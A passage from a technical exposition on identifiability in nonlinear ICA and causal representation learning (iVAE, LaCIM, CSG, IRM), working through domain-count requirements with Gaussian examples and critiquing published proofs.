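By the first equation, the last term of the second is zero, so the product of the two slopes is also zero. At any point, ẑ₁ can therefore vary with the animal or the background but not both. The slopes are continuous and the map from z to ẑ is invertible, so ẑ₁ must vary with the same factor everywhere. For other families, two statistics give two equations in the same two unknowns, the product of slopes and the cross derivative, and both unknowns must be zero if the equations are independent. A single statistic gives only one equation, so k = 1 needs a different argument.

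The third theorem covers k = 1. It assumes that the statistics are not monotonic, so that each one rises in some places and falls in others, and that f has continuous partial derivatives. For two Gaussian factors with mean 0 and changing variances, the only statistic is the square, and the linear equation for the first factor is

z₁² = A₁₁ẑ₁² + A₁₂ẑ₂² + c₁

The left side has zero slope in every direction at every point on the line z₁ = 0. If both weights were nonzero, the right side would have zero slope only at the point where ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are both 0. A smooth invertible change of variables cannot turn a line into a point, so one of the weights must be zero. The published proof similarly compares the surfaces on which the two sides reach a minimum in n dimensions.

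This result alone recovers only z₁². But z₁ is also a continuous, one-to-one function of ẑ₁, so the sign relating the two is the same for every picture. Only that sign and the factor's scale remain unknown.

### Two Gaussian factors

With two factors, we can work out by hand which differences between domains are enough to identify them. The table gives four cases. The means are 0 in the first two rows, and the variances are 1 in the third. Raising a variance from 1 to 4 changes the natural parameter of z² from −0.5 to −0.125, a difference of 0.375.

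| What changes | Domains | Differences from the first domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each variance separately | Variances (1, 1), (4, 1), (1, 4) | (0.375, 0), (0, 0.375) | Component-wise recovery |
| Both variances together | Variances (1, 1), (4, 4), (9, 9) | (0.375, 0.375), (0.444, 0.444) | A rotation survives |
| Means only | Means (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | A rotation survives |
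| Means and variances | Five domains | Four lists of four numbers | Component-wise recovery if the lists are linearly independent |

In the first row, L is diagonal with entries 0.375, so it has full rank, and the square is not monotonic. Both requirements hold, so three domains determine the two factors up to order, sign and scale.

When both variances grow by the same multiple, the columns of L are proportional and L has rank 1. If the two variances start equal, each domain's distribution is equally wide in all directions, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. The same problem arises when they start unequal. With variances (1, 4), (4, 16) and (9, 36), a learner can divide the second factor by 2, which makes the two variances equal in every domain, and then rotate.

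The means-only case fails for a different reason. L has full rank, so the first theorem applies and the factors can be recovered at least up to a linear transformation. However, the statistic is z itself, which is monotonic. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes the three pairs of means to (0, 0), (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), but the variances stay 1 and the factors stay independent, so the rotated model is as valid as the original. More domains with other means would not help, because the same rotation would change their means too.

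Non-negative factors with exponential distributions can be recovered individually, up to order and scale, if their rates are sufficiently diverse across domains. This is because a linear map that takes the set of non-negative factor values exactly onto itself can only reorder and rescale the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues state the same negative result for this case, but they check only that rotation leaves the density formula unchanged and overlook that it makes some non-negative values negative.

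When the means and variances can both change, the two factors have four statistics, so the theorem needs five domains. One suitable set consists of a reference domain, where both factors have mean 0 and variance 1, and four domains that each change one parameter: the first mean to 1, the first variance to 4, the second mean to 1, or the second variance to 4. The resulting L is diagonal, with entries 1, 0.375, 1 and 0.375.

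### What too few domains leave open

Two domains were enough earlier to exclude the 45-degree rotation, but a nonlinear mixing function permits more elaborate changes. Suppose there are only two domains, with variances (1, 1) and (4, 2). The comparison gives one equation, which determines the quantity

h(z) = 0.375z₁² + 0.25z₂²

for every picture, up to the rival's own description of it. The settings that share a value of h form an ellipse. A rival model can slide every setting some way along its own ellipse, moving it faster where probability is sparse or neighbouring ellipses lie close together, so that the same amount of probability passes every point. This leaves the distribution in the first domain unchanged. The density in the second domain equals that in the first multiplied by a function of h alone, and h does not change along an ellipse, so the second distribution is unchanged too.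 The new factors are independent Gaussians in both domains but blend the animal with the background. A third domain can prevent this by adding a second quantity whose curves cross the ellipses.

The required number of domains is sufficient, but fewer are sometimes enough. If two Gaussian factors have variances (1, 1) in one domain and (1, 4) in another, the comparison between domains involves only z₂², which determines the second factor up to sign and scale. For each value of z₂, the learned first factor must then be a continuous, one-to-one function of z₁ with the same Gaussian distribution as z₁, so it can only be z₁ or −z₁. Two domains are enough here because only one factor remains once the other is determined. If there were three factors and only the third changed between domains, a rotation could still mix the first two.

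With n factors and k statistics per factor, each picture has nk unknown statistics. Each domain beyond the reference supplies one equation for them, so solving for them requires nk + 1 domains. Ten Gaussian factors with changing means and variances need 21 domains. The main simulation of Khemakhem and colleagues has at most five factors and uses 40 segments of a time series as domains, while the theorem would require 11 for five factors with k = 2. A label can reduce the number of domains needed because it gives separate information about the factors that cause it.

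Sun and colleagues varied the number of domains in simulated data while keeping the total number of observations fixed. They measured the average correlation between true and learned factors under the best matching. For one of their two groups of factors, the correlation was 0.63 with three domains and 0.71 with five. For the other, it was 0.84 in both cases. When they pooled five domains and withheld the domain labels, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.71, respectively.

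Their results on real photographs of cats and dogs are harder to interpret. With 14 domains instead of 8 and the same number of pictures, LaCIM's accuracy on new domains rose from 63.2% to 66.4%, and the authors suggest that the diversity condition may have become easier to satisfy. But accuracy rose more, from 60.4% to 64.3%, for a similar model that does not separate causal from context factors, so more domains can evidently improve prediction for reasons unrelated to the identifiability theorem.

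### Why "generic" diversity says little about real domains

Sun and colleagues argue that the diversity condition holds generically. Their theorem is that the condition holds unless the differences λ(e) − λ(0), for every possible domain e, all lie in a set of zero volume. The proof is by contradiction. If no choice of domains gave enough independent differences, all the differences would lie in lower-dimensional subspaces, which have zero volume.

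This shows that suitable domains exist among the possible ones, but not that the domains in a given dataset are suitable, because they are finitely many points and so have zero volume. Khemakhem and colleagues state, more usefully, that the condition holds with probability one if the natural parameters are generated randomly and independently, as in their simulations. Singular matrices form a set of zero volume, so independent draws from continuous distributions almost never produce one.

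Real domains do not differ in this way, because a few common causes may drive most of the differences. If photographers differ mainly in how far north they live, then snow, light and the length of the animals' fur will change together. It is also common for a factor's distribution to be exactly the same in every domain. For example, cats may adopt the same poses in the same proportions whoever photographs them. The row of L for a pose statistic then contains only zeros, which places L in the exceptional set of zero volume.

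Some factors may still be identifiable even if others do not vary between domains. If the pose never changes, the subtracted equations contain no pose statistics, but they still constrain the factors that do change. The theorem on single-cell data described earlier covers a case like this, and it recovers only the varying factors individually.

A matrix can be invertible but so close to singular that it is almost useless with finite data. Khemakhem and colleagues say the condition always holds for two factors with mean 0 and variances u and u², where u is a positive number that varies between domains. They use the variances in place of the natural parameters, but the conclusion remains true with the correct parameters for any three different values of u. If u is 1, 2 and 3, the variances are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and the natural parameters in the second and third domains differ from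 those in the first by (0.25, 0.375) and (0.333, 0.444), which point in nearly the same direction.

The smallest singular value of L, which measures how close L is to losing rank, is 0.019 here and 0.375 for the domains with variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4). The genericity argument does not account for this difference. Inverting L can multiply an error in the estimated log-ratios by up to the reciprocal of the smallest singular value, which is about 51 here and 2.7 for the well-separated domains. An error of 0.01 in the log-ratios could therefore become an error of 0.5 in the estimated statistics. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, matching the precision of the well-separated domains would take about 370 times as many observations.

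Sun and colleagues' theorem does not cover this example either, because the pair of parameter differences traces a curve as u varies, and a curve has zero area in the plane. Their condition is therefore much stronger than diversity requires.

Their main theorem allows a further source of differences, because each domain is a mixture of R hidden conditions, such as kinds of weather. The theorem counts combinations of condition and domain rather than domains alone. Five photographers who each work in four kinds of weather would provide 20 combinations, and so 19 differences. There must be at least R domains, and the proportions of the conditions must vary enough between domains to separate the conditions. However, the printed proof gives each condition the same factor distribution in every domain. In that case, the five photographers provide only four distinct distributions, and so three differences.

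### Inspecting the fitted parameters

A practitioner can check for diversity after training, because the fitted model contains an estimate of the natural parameters in each domain. In the ideal case of a correct model and a perfect fit, the fitted matrix L̃ has full rank exactly when L does. If L has full rank, then by the argument above A is invertible and L̃ᵀ = LᵀA, so L̃ also has full rank. The converse follows by exchanging the roles of the two models.

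The size of the fitted parameters depends on the arbitrary scale of the learned factors. For example, doubling a Gaussian factor halves its first natural parameter and divides the second by four. It is therefore sensible to first rescale every learned factor to mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference domain. The practitioner can then put the differences for all available domains, including any beyond the minimum, into one matrix and compute its singular values. If the smallest is close to zero, the matching singular vector gives the combination of statistics that hardly changes. For instance, the variance of the third factor may be nearly constant, or two factors may always change together.

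Sampling error makes almost every estimated matrix invertible, so an invertible estimate is weak evidence on its own that the true matrix is invertible. Suppose a factor has mean 0 and variance 1 in two domains, with 1,000 pictures from each. Even if the learner could observe the factor directly, the two sample means would typically differ by about 0.045, and the estimated matrix would contain small nonzero numbers where the true one has zeros. To judge which singular values are too large to be due to chance, the practitioner can shuffle the domain labels among the pictures and refit the model, repeating this several times to find the range of values that occurs without real differences between domains. Refitting to resampled data with the correct labels shows how stable the original values are.

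Even when the result is clear, the check covers only the theorem's fourth assumption, and violations of other assumptions can make the matrix look better than it is. If one photographer uses a tinted lens, the domains do not share f, but the model may account for the tint by giving that photographer an unusual distribution of factors. This adds a difference to L̃ that has nothing to do with the scenes. Dependence between factors within a domain, or training that stops at a poor solution, can also distort the estimates. A one-statistic model would pass the check in the means-only example, where L has full rank but the factors can still be rotated. The theorem also gives no threshold for how large the smallest singular value should be.

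### Weaker assumptions and their price

Under the exponential-family assumption, a more flexible model needs more domains, because each additional statistic per factor requires n more domains. This causes a difficulty for Sun and colleagues' extension to general smooth distributions. They approximate such distributions by exponential families with more and more statistics, and call the result asymptotic identifiability. But if the number of domains and hidden conditions is fixed, the approximation eventually has too many statistics for their theorem to apply.

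Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, avoid this by letting each factor have any sufficiently smooth density. Let ΔGᵢ(zᵢ, e) be the difference between the log-densities of factor i in domain e and in the reference domain. Subtracting the reference domain as before shows that the sum of these functions over the true factors equals a similar sum over the learned ones. Differentiating with respect to two different learned factors, ẑ_s and ẑ_t, makes the learned side vanish and leaves

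Σᵢ [ΔGᵢ″ (∂zᵢ/∂ẑ_s)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ_t) + ΔGᵢ′ ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑ_s∂ẑ_t] = 0

where the primes are derivatives with respect to zᵢ. For each pair of learned factors, this equation has 2n unknowns, namely a product of slopes and a cross derivative for every true factor. If 2n domains besides the reference give linearly independent coefficients, all the unknowns are zero, and each true factor depends on only one learned factor.

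The 2019 theorem therefore requires 2n + 1 domains, however complicated the densities are. For ten factors with five statistics each, this is 21 domains instead of the 51 in the first theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues. However, its condition is harder to check. The coefficients depend on the factors' values as well as on the domain, and they must be independent at every setting of the factors, so no single matrix of parameters can confirm the condition. It always fails for exponential families with one statistic, since ΔGᵢ′ and ΔGᵢ″ are then multiples of the same parameter difference. The theorem also recovers each factor only up to an arbitrary invertible function, whereas the Gaussian model leaves only scale and shift undetermined. It assumes noise-free data with as many observed variables as factors.

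Another possibility is to do without domain labels. Willetts and Paige found that clustering models, which don't use these labels, were about as repeatable as iVAE. Both kinds of model were more repeatable than an ordinary variational autoencoder, but they consider the difference unlikely to matter in practice. They do not claim to have overturned the 1999 impossibility result, which concerns models that can represent any function. They attribute the repeatability to the biases of particular networks and training methods.

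Kivva, Rajendran, Ravikumar and Aragam (2022) later gave a theoretical basis for such models in *Identifiability of Deep Generative Models without Auxiliary Information*. The factors follow a mixture of Gaussians, and the learner does not know which component produced a given picture. The mixing function is injective, continuous and piecewise affine (made of flat pieces), as in networks whose units output either zero or a linear function of their input. On each piece, the noise-free data have the density of a Gaussian mixture, whose values in any small region determine the whole mixture. This lets the learner recover the factors up to an affine transformation (a linear map and a shift).

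To separate individual factors, the theorem requires that they be independent within each component and that their variances all change by different ratios between the same two components. Only reordering and rescaling the factors can then keep them uncorrelated in both components. For example, two factors could have variances (1, 1) in one component and (1, 4) in the other, giving ratios of 1 and 4. If both variances grew by the same multiple instead, rotating the factors could also keep them uncorrelated.

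| Assumption about the factors | Domains for n factors | With n = 10 | What remains unknown about each factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential family, one non-monotonic statistic | n + 1 | 11 | A transformation that the statistic allows |
| Exponential family, k ≥ 2 statistics | nk + 1 | 21 for k = 2, 51 for k = 5 | A transformation that the statistics allow |
| Any smooth density | 2n + 1 | 21 | Any invertible function |
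| Gaussian mixture with unlabelled components, piecewise-affine mixing | One | One | Scale and shift |

The last row replaces the differences between domains with the strict assumption that f is piecewise affine. If f can be any smooth function, a single mixture leaves the factors undetermined. Khemakhem and colleagues show that the rotation argument described earlier extends to dependent factors, such as those that follow a mixture. The theorem for unlabelled mixtures excludes the alternative model this argument produces only because its mixing function is not piecewise affine. However, a piecewise-affine function with enough pieces can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. As the pieces become smaller and more numerous, a piecewise-affine model can come closer to the excluded alternative, and telling the two apart should take more data.

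The choice of labels matters even when they are available. Willetts and Paige point out that the same objects can be divided by shape or by colour, and they expect each division to give a different representation. But if both divisions met the theorem's assumptions for the same factors, they would give the same representation up to the stated ambiguity. So if two correct, well-fitted models differ by more than that ambiguity, at least one division violates the assumptions. In the photographs, animal and background might be independent within each photographer's collection but not within each season, in which case the seasons would not be valid domains.

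## Separating the causes of a label from its context

Comparing domains treats all the factors alike. A label such as "dog" depends on the animal but not on the ground beneath it, so it provides information about only some of the factors. LaCIM uses this difference to separate a causal factor S from a context factor Z. S contains the features of the animal that determine the label Y. Z contains everything else that affects the picture X, such as the background and the light. Both may consist of several numbers.

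The confounder C is the time and weather of an outing, which influences both the animal and the background. The domain variable D stands for the photographer's habits. The learner observes neither. In the version that their main theorem covers, Sun and colleagues assume

C = h₁(D, ε_C), S = h₂(C, D, ε_S), Z = h₃(C, D, ε_Z)

X = f(S, Z) + ε_X, Y = g(S) + ε_Y

where all the noise variables are independent.

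### What shifts and what stays the same

D appears in the equations for C, S and Z but not in those for X and Y. P(X | S, Z) and P(Y | S) are therefore the same in every domain. P(C) and P(S, Z | C) can differ between domains, and so can anything that depends on them, including P(Y | X).

Suppose that 80% of the first photographer's outings are on sunny mornings and 20% on snowy evenings, while the second has the opposite proportions. On a sunny morning, a picture by either photographer shows a dog with probability 0.8 and, independently, has grass in the background with probability 0.9. On a snowy evening, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Dogs appear in 78% of the first photographer's pictures with grass, but in only 62% of the second's. A third photographer who takes dogs out in the snow would change P(S, Z | C) itself, and grass could even become a sign of a cat.

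The model also assumes that neither X nor Y causes the other. Sun and colleagues give the example of a clinician who records a patient's disease status while performing an ultrasound scan. Liu and colleagues argue similarly that a broken camera sensor would not change how a photographer labels the scene. The argument is less convincing for datasets in which annotators label stored pictures, because a fault in the picture could change the label.

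P(Y | S) would also vary if the confounder affected the label directly. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2024) considers such a problem, where a hidden confounder changes how the inputs relate to the label. The best predictor then depends on the confounder's value, which is unknown in training and in use.

### The identifiability theorem

For a noise-free picture x, let S(x) and Z(x) be the true factors, and let S̃(x) and Z̃(x) be those that a rival model assigns to it. Sun and colleagues call the true model identifiable if every rival with the same distribution of X and Y in each training domain satisfies

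T̃_S(S̃(x)) = M_S T_S(S(x)) + a_S

T̃_Z(Z̃(x)) = M_Z T_Z(Z(x)) + a_Z

p̃(y | S̃(x)) = p(y | S(x))

In the first two equations, each factor in S or Z corresponds to a single factor in the same group of the rival model. In the third, the rival model predicts labels from its causal factor exactly as the true model does. M_S and M_Z are permutation matrices in the definition, but the proof shows only that they are block permutation matrices, which also allow rescaling. No proof could rule out rescaling, because the units of the factors are arbitrary.

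The theorem assumes C takes R values and there are m domains. Given the value of C and the domain, the factors are independent and follow exponential families. S has q_S factors with k_S statistics each, and Z has q_Z factors with k_Z statistics each. For either group, Γ(c, e) stands for the natural parameters when C = c in domain e. The table lists the remaining assumptions.

| | Assumption | Purpose |
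|---|---|---|
| 1 | The characteristic functions of ε_X and ε_Y are nonzero almost everywhere | Removes noise from the pictures and labels |
| 2 | f has continuous first and second derivatives, and f and g are bijective | A noise-free picture determines S and Z, and a noise-free label determines S |
| 3 | Each factor's statistics are linearly independent and twice differentiable | Separates the single factors within S and within Z |
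| 4 | The possible values of (T_S, T_Z) include an open set in q_S k_S + q_Z k_Z dimensions | Separates the conditions that are mixed together within a domain |
| 5 | The m × R matrix L of probabilities P(C = c \| e) has full column rank, as does the matrix of differences Γ(c, e) − Γ(c₁, e₁) for each group | Provides enough different conditions and domains |

### What the label reveals in a single domain

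Much of the conclusion follows from the first two assumptions. The picture noise ε_X and the label noise ε_Y are independent, so the characteristic function of the pair (ε_X, ε_Y) is the product of their individual characteristic functions. If both of these are nonzero almost everywhere, so is the product. Deconvolving pictures and labels jointly therefore recovers the distribution of the noise-free pairs (f(S, Z), g(S)). Deconvolving them separately would lose track of which label belongs to which picture.

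A rival model that fits the data must give the same noise-free label to almost every noise-free picture, so

g̃(S̃(x)) = g(S(x)), and hence S̃(x) = g̃⁻¹(g(S(x)))

The learned causal factor is thus an invertible function of the true one and contains nothing from the background. In the 2020 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues call this the "information intersection" property of S, because the picture and the label both determine it. They use it in a proof for several domains, but the argument above works in each domain separately. The argument also gives the third equation of the definition, since both models predict labels from g(S) plus the same noise. The diversity condition is therefore not needed to learn S as a group, or to learn the true rule for predicting the label from it.

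The condition on the label noise is not needed either. If the label noise has mean zero, g(S(x)) is the average label among pictures with the noise-free version x. Ordinary regression on noise-free pictures would therefore also recover S, even if dogs mostly stand on grass, as long as the data include enough exceptions. If the background completely determined the animal, no method could determine whether the animal or the background caused the label.

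With a single domain, however, the learned Z can still depend on S. Suppose that snow and light are independent Gaussian factors with variance 1, and that a rival model rotates them by an angle that depends on the animal's size. For every size, the rotated factors have the same distribution as before, and the mixing function can undo the rotation because the model also includes the size. The pictures and labels stay the same, but the learned context factors do not determine the amount of snow unless the animal's size is also known. Domains with different variances rule out this rival and also separate the individual factors within S.

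### Why the label reduces the number of domains

In the simplest case, each domain has only one condition, so S and Z are independent within it. Let Δλ_S(e) and Δλ_Z(e) be the differences in natural parameters between domain e and the reference domain. The log-ratio of the densities of noise-free labels in the two domains is

Δλ_S(e)·T_S(S) + constant

and for noise-free pictures it is

Δλ_S(e)·T_S(S) + Δλ_Z(e)·T_Z(Z) + constant

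For each domain beyond the reference, a rival model must satisfy two equations. The first involves only S, the causes of the label, and the second involves both S and Z, the context. Subtracting the first from the second leaves an equation for Z alone, so each of these domains gives one equation for S and another for Z. Without labels, each would give only one equation, for S and Z together.

Suppose there are two causal and two context factors, with two statistics each. Each group then has four unknown statistics, and four domains beyond the reference provide four equations for each. The total is five domains, whereas the theorem without labels requires nine. In general, the number falls from q_S k_S + q_Z k_Z + 1 to

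max(q_S k_S, q_Z k_Z) + 1

The reduction is largest when the groups are equal in size. With one causal factor and ten context factors, and two statistics for each factor, the number falls only from 23 to 21.

### Hidden conditions within a domain

When each photographer goes out in both kinds of weather, the density of noise-free pictures in a collection is a mixture:

q_e(x) = Σ_r P(C = c_r | e) q(x | c_r, e)

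The 2020 proof first cites a 1965 theorem of Ole Barndorff-Nielsen to argue that the true model and its rival have the same mixture weights P(C = c_r | e). It then subtracts the rival's mixture from the true one in each domain. The resulting equations have the form LΔ = 0, where Δ lists the differences between the true and rival densities for the R conditions. If L has full column rank, Δ must be zero, so the two models have the same density under each condition, and the proof can then treat each condition as a domain.

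This is why the step needs at least as many domains as conditions. The two photographers above have weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which are enough to separate two kinds of outing. If both had gone out on sunny mornings equally often, L would have two identical rows, and the step would fail.

This step (equation 67 in the 2020 version) uses the same components in every domain, although the model lets them differ. If they differ, so does Δ, and the m equations contain mR unknown densities instead of R. The rank of L is then not enough to show that the unknowns are zero.

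One way to repair the proof is to assume that photographers differ only in how often they go out in each kind of weather. The R conditions then provide R − 1 differences, so the example with two causal and two context factors needs at least five conditions and five photographers. The assumption also excludes the photographer who takes dogs out in the snow. The alternative is to identify the mixture components within each domain separately. All mR combinations of condition and domain would then count, as Sun and colleagues assume when they require mR to be at least max(q_S k_S, q_Z k_Z) + 1. The rank of L would no longer matter, but the argument would depend entirely on the theorem about mixtures.

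That theorem compares mixtures drawn from the same exponential family, but an alternative model may have its own mixing function and statistics. Suppose the alternative's first component is 90% of the true first component plus 10% of the second, and its second component has these proportions reversed. Weights of (0.875, 0.125) for one photographer and (0.125, 0.875) for the other reproduce both collections exactly. If the true components were Gaussian, these blends would not be, but a different mixing function might turn them into members of an acceptable family. The requirement that S and Z be independent within each condition may rule out such alternatives, but the 2020 proof does not show this.

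The fourth assumption is also too strong as stated. It fails for a Gaussian factor with statistics z and z², because the points (z, z²) form a parabola, which contains no open region of the plane. For the same reason, it fails for all differentiable statistics if any factor has more than one. It can hold with one statistic per factor, but then the proof also needs the statistics to be non-monotonic, which the theorem doesn't state. For example, two Gaussian context factors satisfy all five assumptions when only their means change, but a rotation can still mix them, as shown earlier. The missing requirement is easy to add, and for finite mixtures of Gaussians other well-known results can replace the fourth assumption. With only one condition in each domain, that assumption is unnecessary.

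### Numerical labels and class labels

The requirement that g be bijective limits the dimension of S. A label that consists of one number allows S only one dimension, because no continuous function can map a plane one-to-one into a line. The example with two causal factors therefore needs a label with at least two numbers, such as the animal's height and weight. If the only label is weight, which depends on both height and build, S has to represent the expected weight, and Z has to represent the remaining differences between animals of equal weight. S is thus the noise-free label on another scale, and it need not match what a biologist would call the separate causes of weight.

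For class labels such as cat and dog, Sun and colleagues prove only asymptotic identifiability, which means that for any ε > 0, some identifiable model gives distributions within ε of the original in every training domain. This does not make the original model identifiable, because models that are clearly not identifiable can have the same property. For example, two Gaussian factors with variance 1 in every domain can be rotated freely, but raising the first variance to 1 + δ in one domain and the second in another makes them identifiable, and δ can be as small as desired.

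An exact result is possible under another condition, which is that each value of S gives a different probability that a photographer would label the picture "dog". The learner can deconvolve the pictures labelled "dog" and those labelled "cat" separately, then calculate this probability for a noise-free picture from how common it is in each group and how large the groups are. The probability depends only on S, so under this condition it determines S. With two classes the probability is a single number, which again limits S to one dimension, and K classes allow at most K − 1 dimensions.

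The labels must also be somewhat uncertain. If photographers never make mistakes, the probability of a label is always 0 or 1, and the label identifies only the class. Another model could then mix the background into its features of a dog, as long as this never changed the class from dog to cat. It would still make correct predictions on noise-free pictures, but its causal factor would be wrong because it included the background.

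### Learning from one training domain

Liu and colleagues mainly study the single-domain case. Their causal semantic generative model (CSG) has the same division as LaCIM, but the causes of the label are called semantic factors and the context is called variation factors. It has no domain variable or confounder, and the two groups can depend on each other in any way. Under its identifiability theorem, the learned semantic factors are an invertible function of the true ones, while the learned variation factors may still contain semantic information. The argument from noise-free pairs gives the same result.

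The theorem covers both numerical and class labels. It assumes additive noise, a bijective f, an injective g and one of the two noise conditions described earlier. It also requires the logarithm of the factors' joint density and its first two derivatives to be bounded. Every combination of animal and background must therefore occur with some minimum density, which excludes a collection where all dogs stand on grass and all cats on snow. Taken literally, this requirement also excludes Gaussian factors, whose density has no positive minimum.

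Recovering the causal factor does not by itself settle how to predict labels in a new domain. The difficulty comes from noise in the pictures. Take a picture with two pixels:

x₁ = s + ε, x₂ = z

where s and z are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the expected label is s, and ε has variance 1. The best prediction in this domain is 0.26x₁ + 0.59x₂, which gives more weight to the background than to the animal. This is not a failure to learn the model, because the background really does help when the view of the animal is poor. If the noise variance were 0.01, the best prediction would be 0.97x₁ + 0.02x₂.

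Suppose the correlation is −0.8 in a new domain. The table shows the average squared error of three rules for predicting s when the noise variance is 1. Always guessing the mean would give an error of 1.

| Assumption about the factors | Prediction | Error with correlation 0.8 | Error with correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the training domain | 0.26x₁ + 0.59x₂ | 0.26 | 1.65 |
| Independent | 0.5x₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
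| As in the new domain | 0.26x₁ − 0.59x₂ | 1.65 | 0.26 |

Liu and colleagues' variant CSG-ind uses the independent distribution in the second row. It keeps the learned f and g but replaces the joint distribution of the factors with the product of their separate distributions. This loses some accuracy where the old correlation persists but prevents much larger errors where it reverses. Another variant, CSG-DA, learns the new distribution from unlabelled pictures in the new domain. Liu and colleagues prove that its predictions are optimal there if it has recovered the semantic factors and fits the new pictures exactly.

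For predictions made without data from the new domain, they give a bound on the average squared difference from the optimal prediction. Up to higher-order terms in the noise, it is

σ⁴ B₁⁴ B₂² E‖∇ log(p̃/p)‖²

where σ² is the variance of the picture noise, B₁ and B₂ limit the slopes of f⁻¹ and g, and p and p̃ are the factor densities that the model uses and that hold in the new domain. The average is over the new domain. In the two-pixel example with noise variance 0.01, the formula gives 0.0040 for the training distribution, and the actual value is 0.0019. For the independent distribution it gives 0.0004. The bound supports CSG-ind in this case, but it would favour the training distribution if the correlation stayed the same.

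The 2020 version of LaCIM has a similar bound for a single picture. The bound is proportional to the variance of S given that picture, and it also depends on the largest slope of the ratio between the two domains' densities of S given the picture. For Gaussian factors whose mean shifts, this ratio grows exponentially, so its slope has no maximum and the bound is infinite.

Liu and colleagues tested CSG on handwritten zeros and ones. In the training images, they shifted each zero about 5 pixels to the left and each one about 5 pixels to the right. On unshifted test digits, standard training reached an accuracy of 42.9%, CSG 81.4%, CSG-ind 82.6%, and CSG-DA, which also used unlabelled test images, 97.6%. When the test digits had random shifts with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the accuracies were 47.8%, 61.7%, 62.3% and 72.0%, in the same order.

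The theorem does not readily explain this success. The training shifts had a standard deviation of 1 pixel, so a zero had less than one chance in a million of landing at the centre or further right. The training data therefore contained almost none of the combinations of digit and position that the theorem needs. The improvement is better evidence for the model's structure and training than for the theorem. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the gains varied. With cartoons as the new domain, accuracy rose from 77.9% with standard training to 84.6% with CSG-ind, but with art it rose only from 88.1% to 88.6%.

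### When the content causes the style

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Latent Causal Content for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, propose a model they call latent covariate shift. Content factors z_c cause the label and influence the style factors z_s, which serve as context. Independent noise variables n_c and n_s affect z_c and z_s respectively, and their distributions differ between domains. The distribution of content can therefore change between domains, and with it the distribution of labels, but P(y | z_c) stays the same.

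This model as a whole is not identifiable. Suppose that z_s = z_c + n_s and the noise-free picture is f(z_c, z_s). Another model can set z_s = n_s and generate the picture as f(z_c, z_c + z_s), which gives the same picture for every z_c and n_s. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether the content influences the style or the mixing function combines the two. This ambiguity is harmless for prediction, because the label depends only on the content.

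To find the content, the method first uses the iVAE theorem to recover the individual noise variables up to order and scale. It then assigns to n_c the noise variables on which the label depends. The paper describes this as recovering the content up to scaling, but the function from n_c to z_c is unknown, so in general the content is only block-identifiable.

The method uses the label only to sort the noise variables, so the label need not determine the content. The method can therefore identify several content factors from a cat-or-dog label, which LaCIM's theorem does not allow. But it needs as many domains as iVAE, which is nine in the example with four factors and two statistics each. The noise variables should also be sorted within each domain. If one photographer mostly photographs dogs on grass and another mostly photographs cats on snow, background noise will be associated with the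 label in the pooled pictures even when it is independent of the label within each collection.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that LaCIM's confounder is redundant, because its identifiability result still holds if the confounder is absorbed into the domain index. This is correct when each domain has only one condition, since S and Z are then independent given the domain. It does not apply to the full model, where the data include who took each picture but not the weather. Their own model is restricted in a different way, because the iVAE theorem requires all domains to share the function that turns noise variables into pictures. For example, if z_s = z_c + n_s in every domain, changing the noise distribution can weaken the association between content and style but cannot reverse it. LaCIM's equations allow a reversal, such as a photographer who prefers dogs on snow, but the mixture step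 in its proof does not.

### Looking for invariant predictions directly

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a representation Φ(x) for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain, without modeling how pictures arise. With squared error and unrestricted classifiers, the average label given Φ(x) must be the same in every domain. If pictures have no noise, Φ(x) = S satisfies this condition, because the average label is then g(S) in every domain. A representation that uses the background as a substitute for the animal generally violates the condition when the correlation between the two changes across domains.

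Liu and colleagues object that IRM and related methods assume that the rule for inferring factors from pictures is the same in all domains. In their view, only the process that generates pictures from factors is the same. A carelessly written digit may be a 3 or a 5, and the better guess depends on how common each digit is in the domain. The same problem arises in the two-pixel example if the variance of s changes. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and Φ(x) = x₁, which shows only the animal. The best prediction is 0.5x₁ in a domain where s has variance 1 and 0.8x₁ in a domain where s has variance 4. IRM would therefore reject this representation, even though P(Y | S) is the same in both domains and the representation excludes the background.

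IRM can fail even when an invariant representation exists. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed in 2021 that in a linear model with fewer domains than context dimensions, a predictor that uses the context can satisfy IRM's constraint and have lower training error than the invariant predictor. In a nonlinear model, they constructed predictors that nearly satisfy the constraint in training but rely on the context when the data differ from the training data. In the same year, Pritish Kamath and colleagues found that the simplified penalty used in practice can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems, and can lead to worse results than ordinary training.

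## Recovering the causal relations among the factors

The methods described so far treat the factors as independent within a domain or, like LaCIM, as independent once a hidden condition such as the weather is fixed. This is a poor description when one factor causes another. Cold air preserves snow, so the coldness of the air z₁ affects the depth of the snow z₂ in any weather. A simple model of this is

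z₁ = n₁, z₂ = λz₁ + n₂

where the weight λ measures the strength of the influence and the noises n₁ and n₂ are independent. As before, n₂ includes the effect of wind. If n₂ is Gaussian with variance v₂, the log-density of the factors contains the term λz₁z₂/v₂. A model with independent factors cannot produce this term, because its log-density is a sum of functions of one factor each.

With a flexible mixing function, a model with independent factors can still fit the data. If λ is the same in every domain, the model can use n₁ and n₂ as its factors and let the mixing function add λn₁ to the snow. Even if λ differs between two domains, Gaussian factors always have two weighted sums that are uncorrelated in both, so the model can use these blends of coldness and snow depth as its factors. With three domains, there is generally no such pair of sums.

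The task is therefore to recover the factors, the graph of which factors cause which, and the mechanism that produces each factor from its causes. With all three, we can predict how changing one factor affects the others, which we can't do from a list of factors alone. For example, a snow machine makes the snow deeper without cooling the air, while a cold spell changes both.

### Three ambiguities in a linear model

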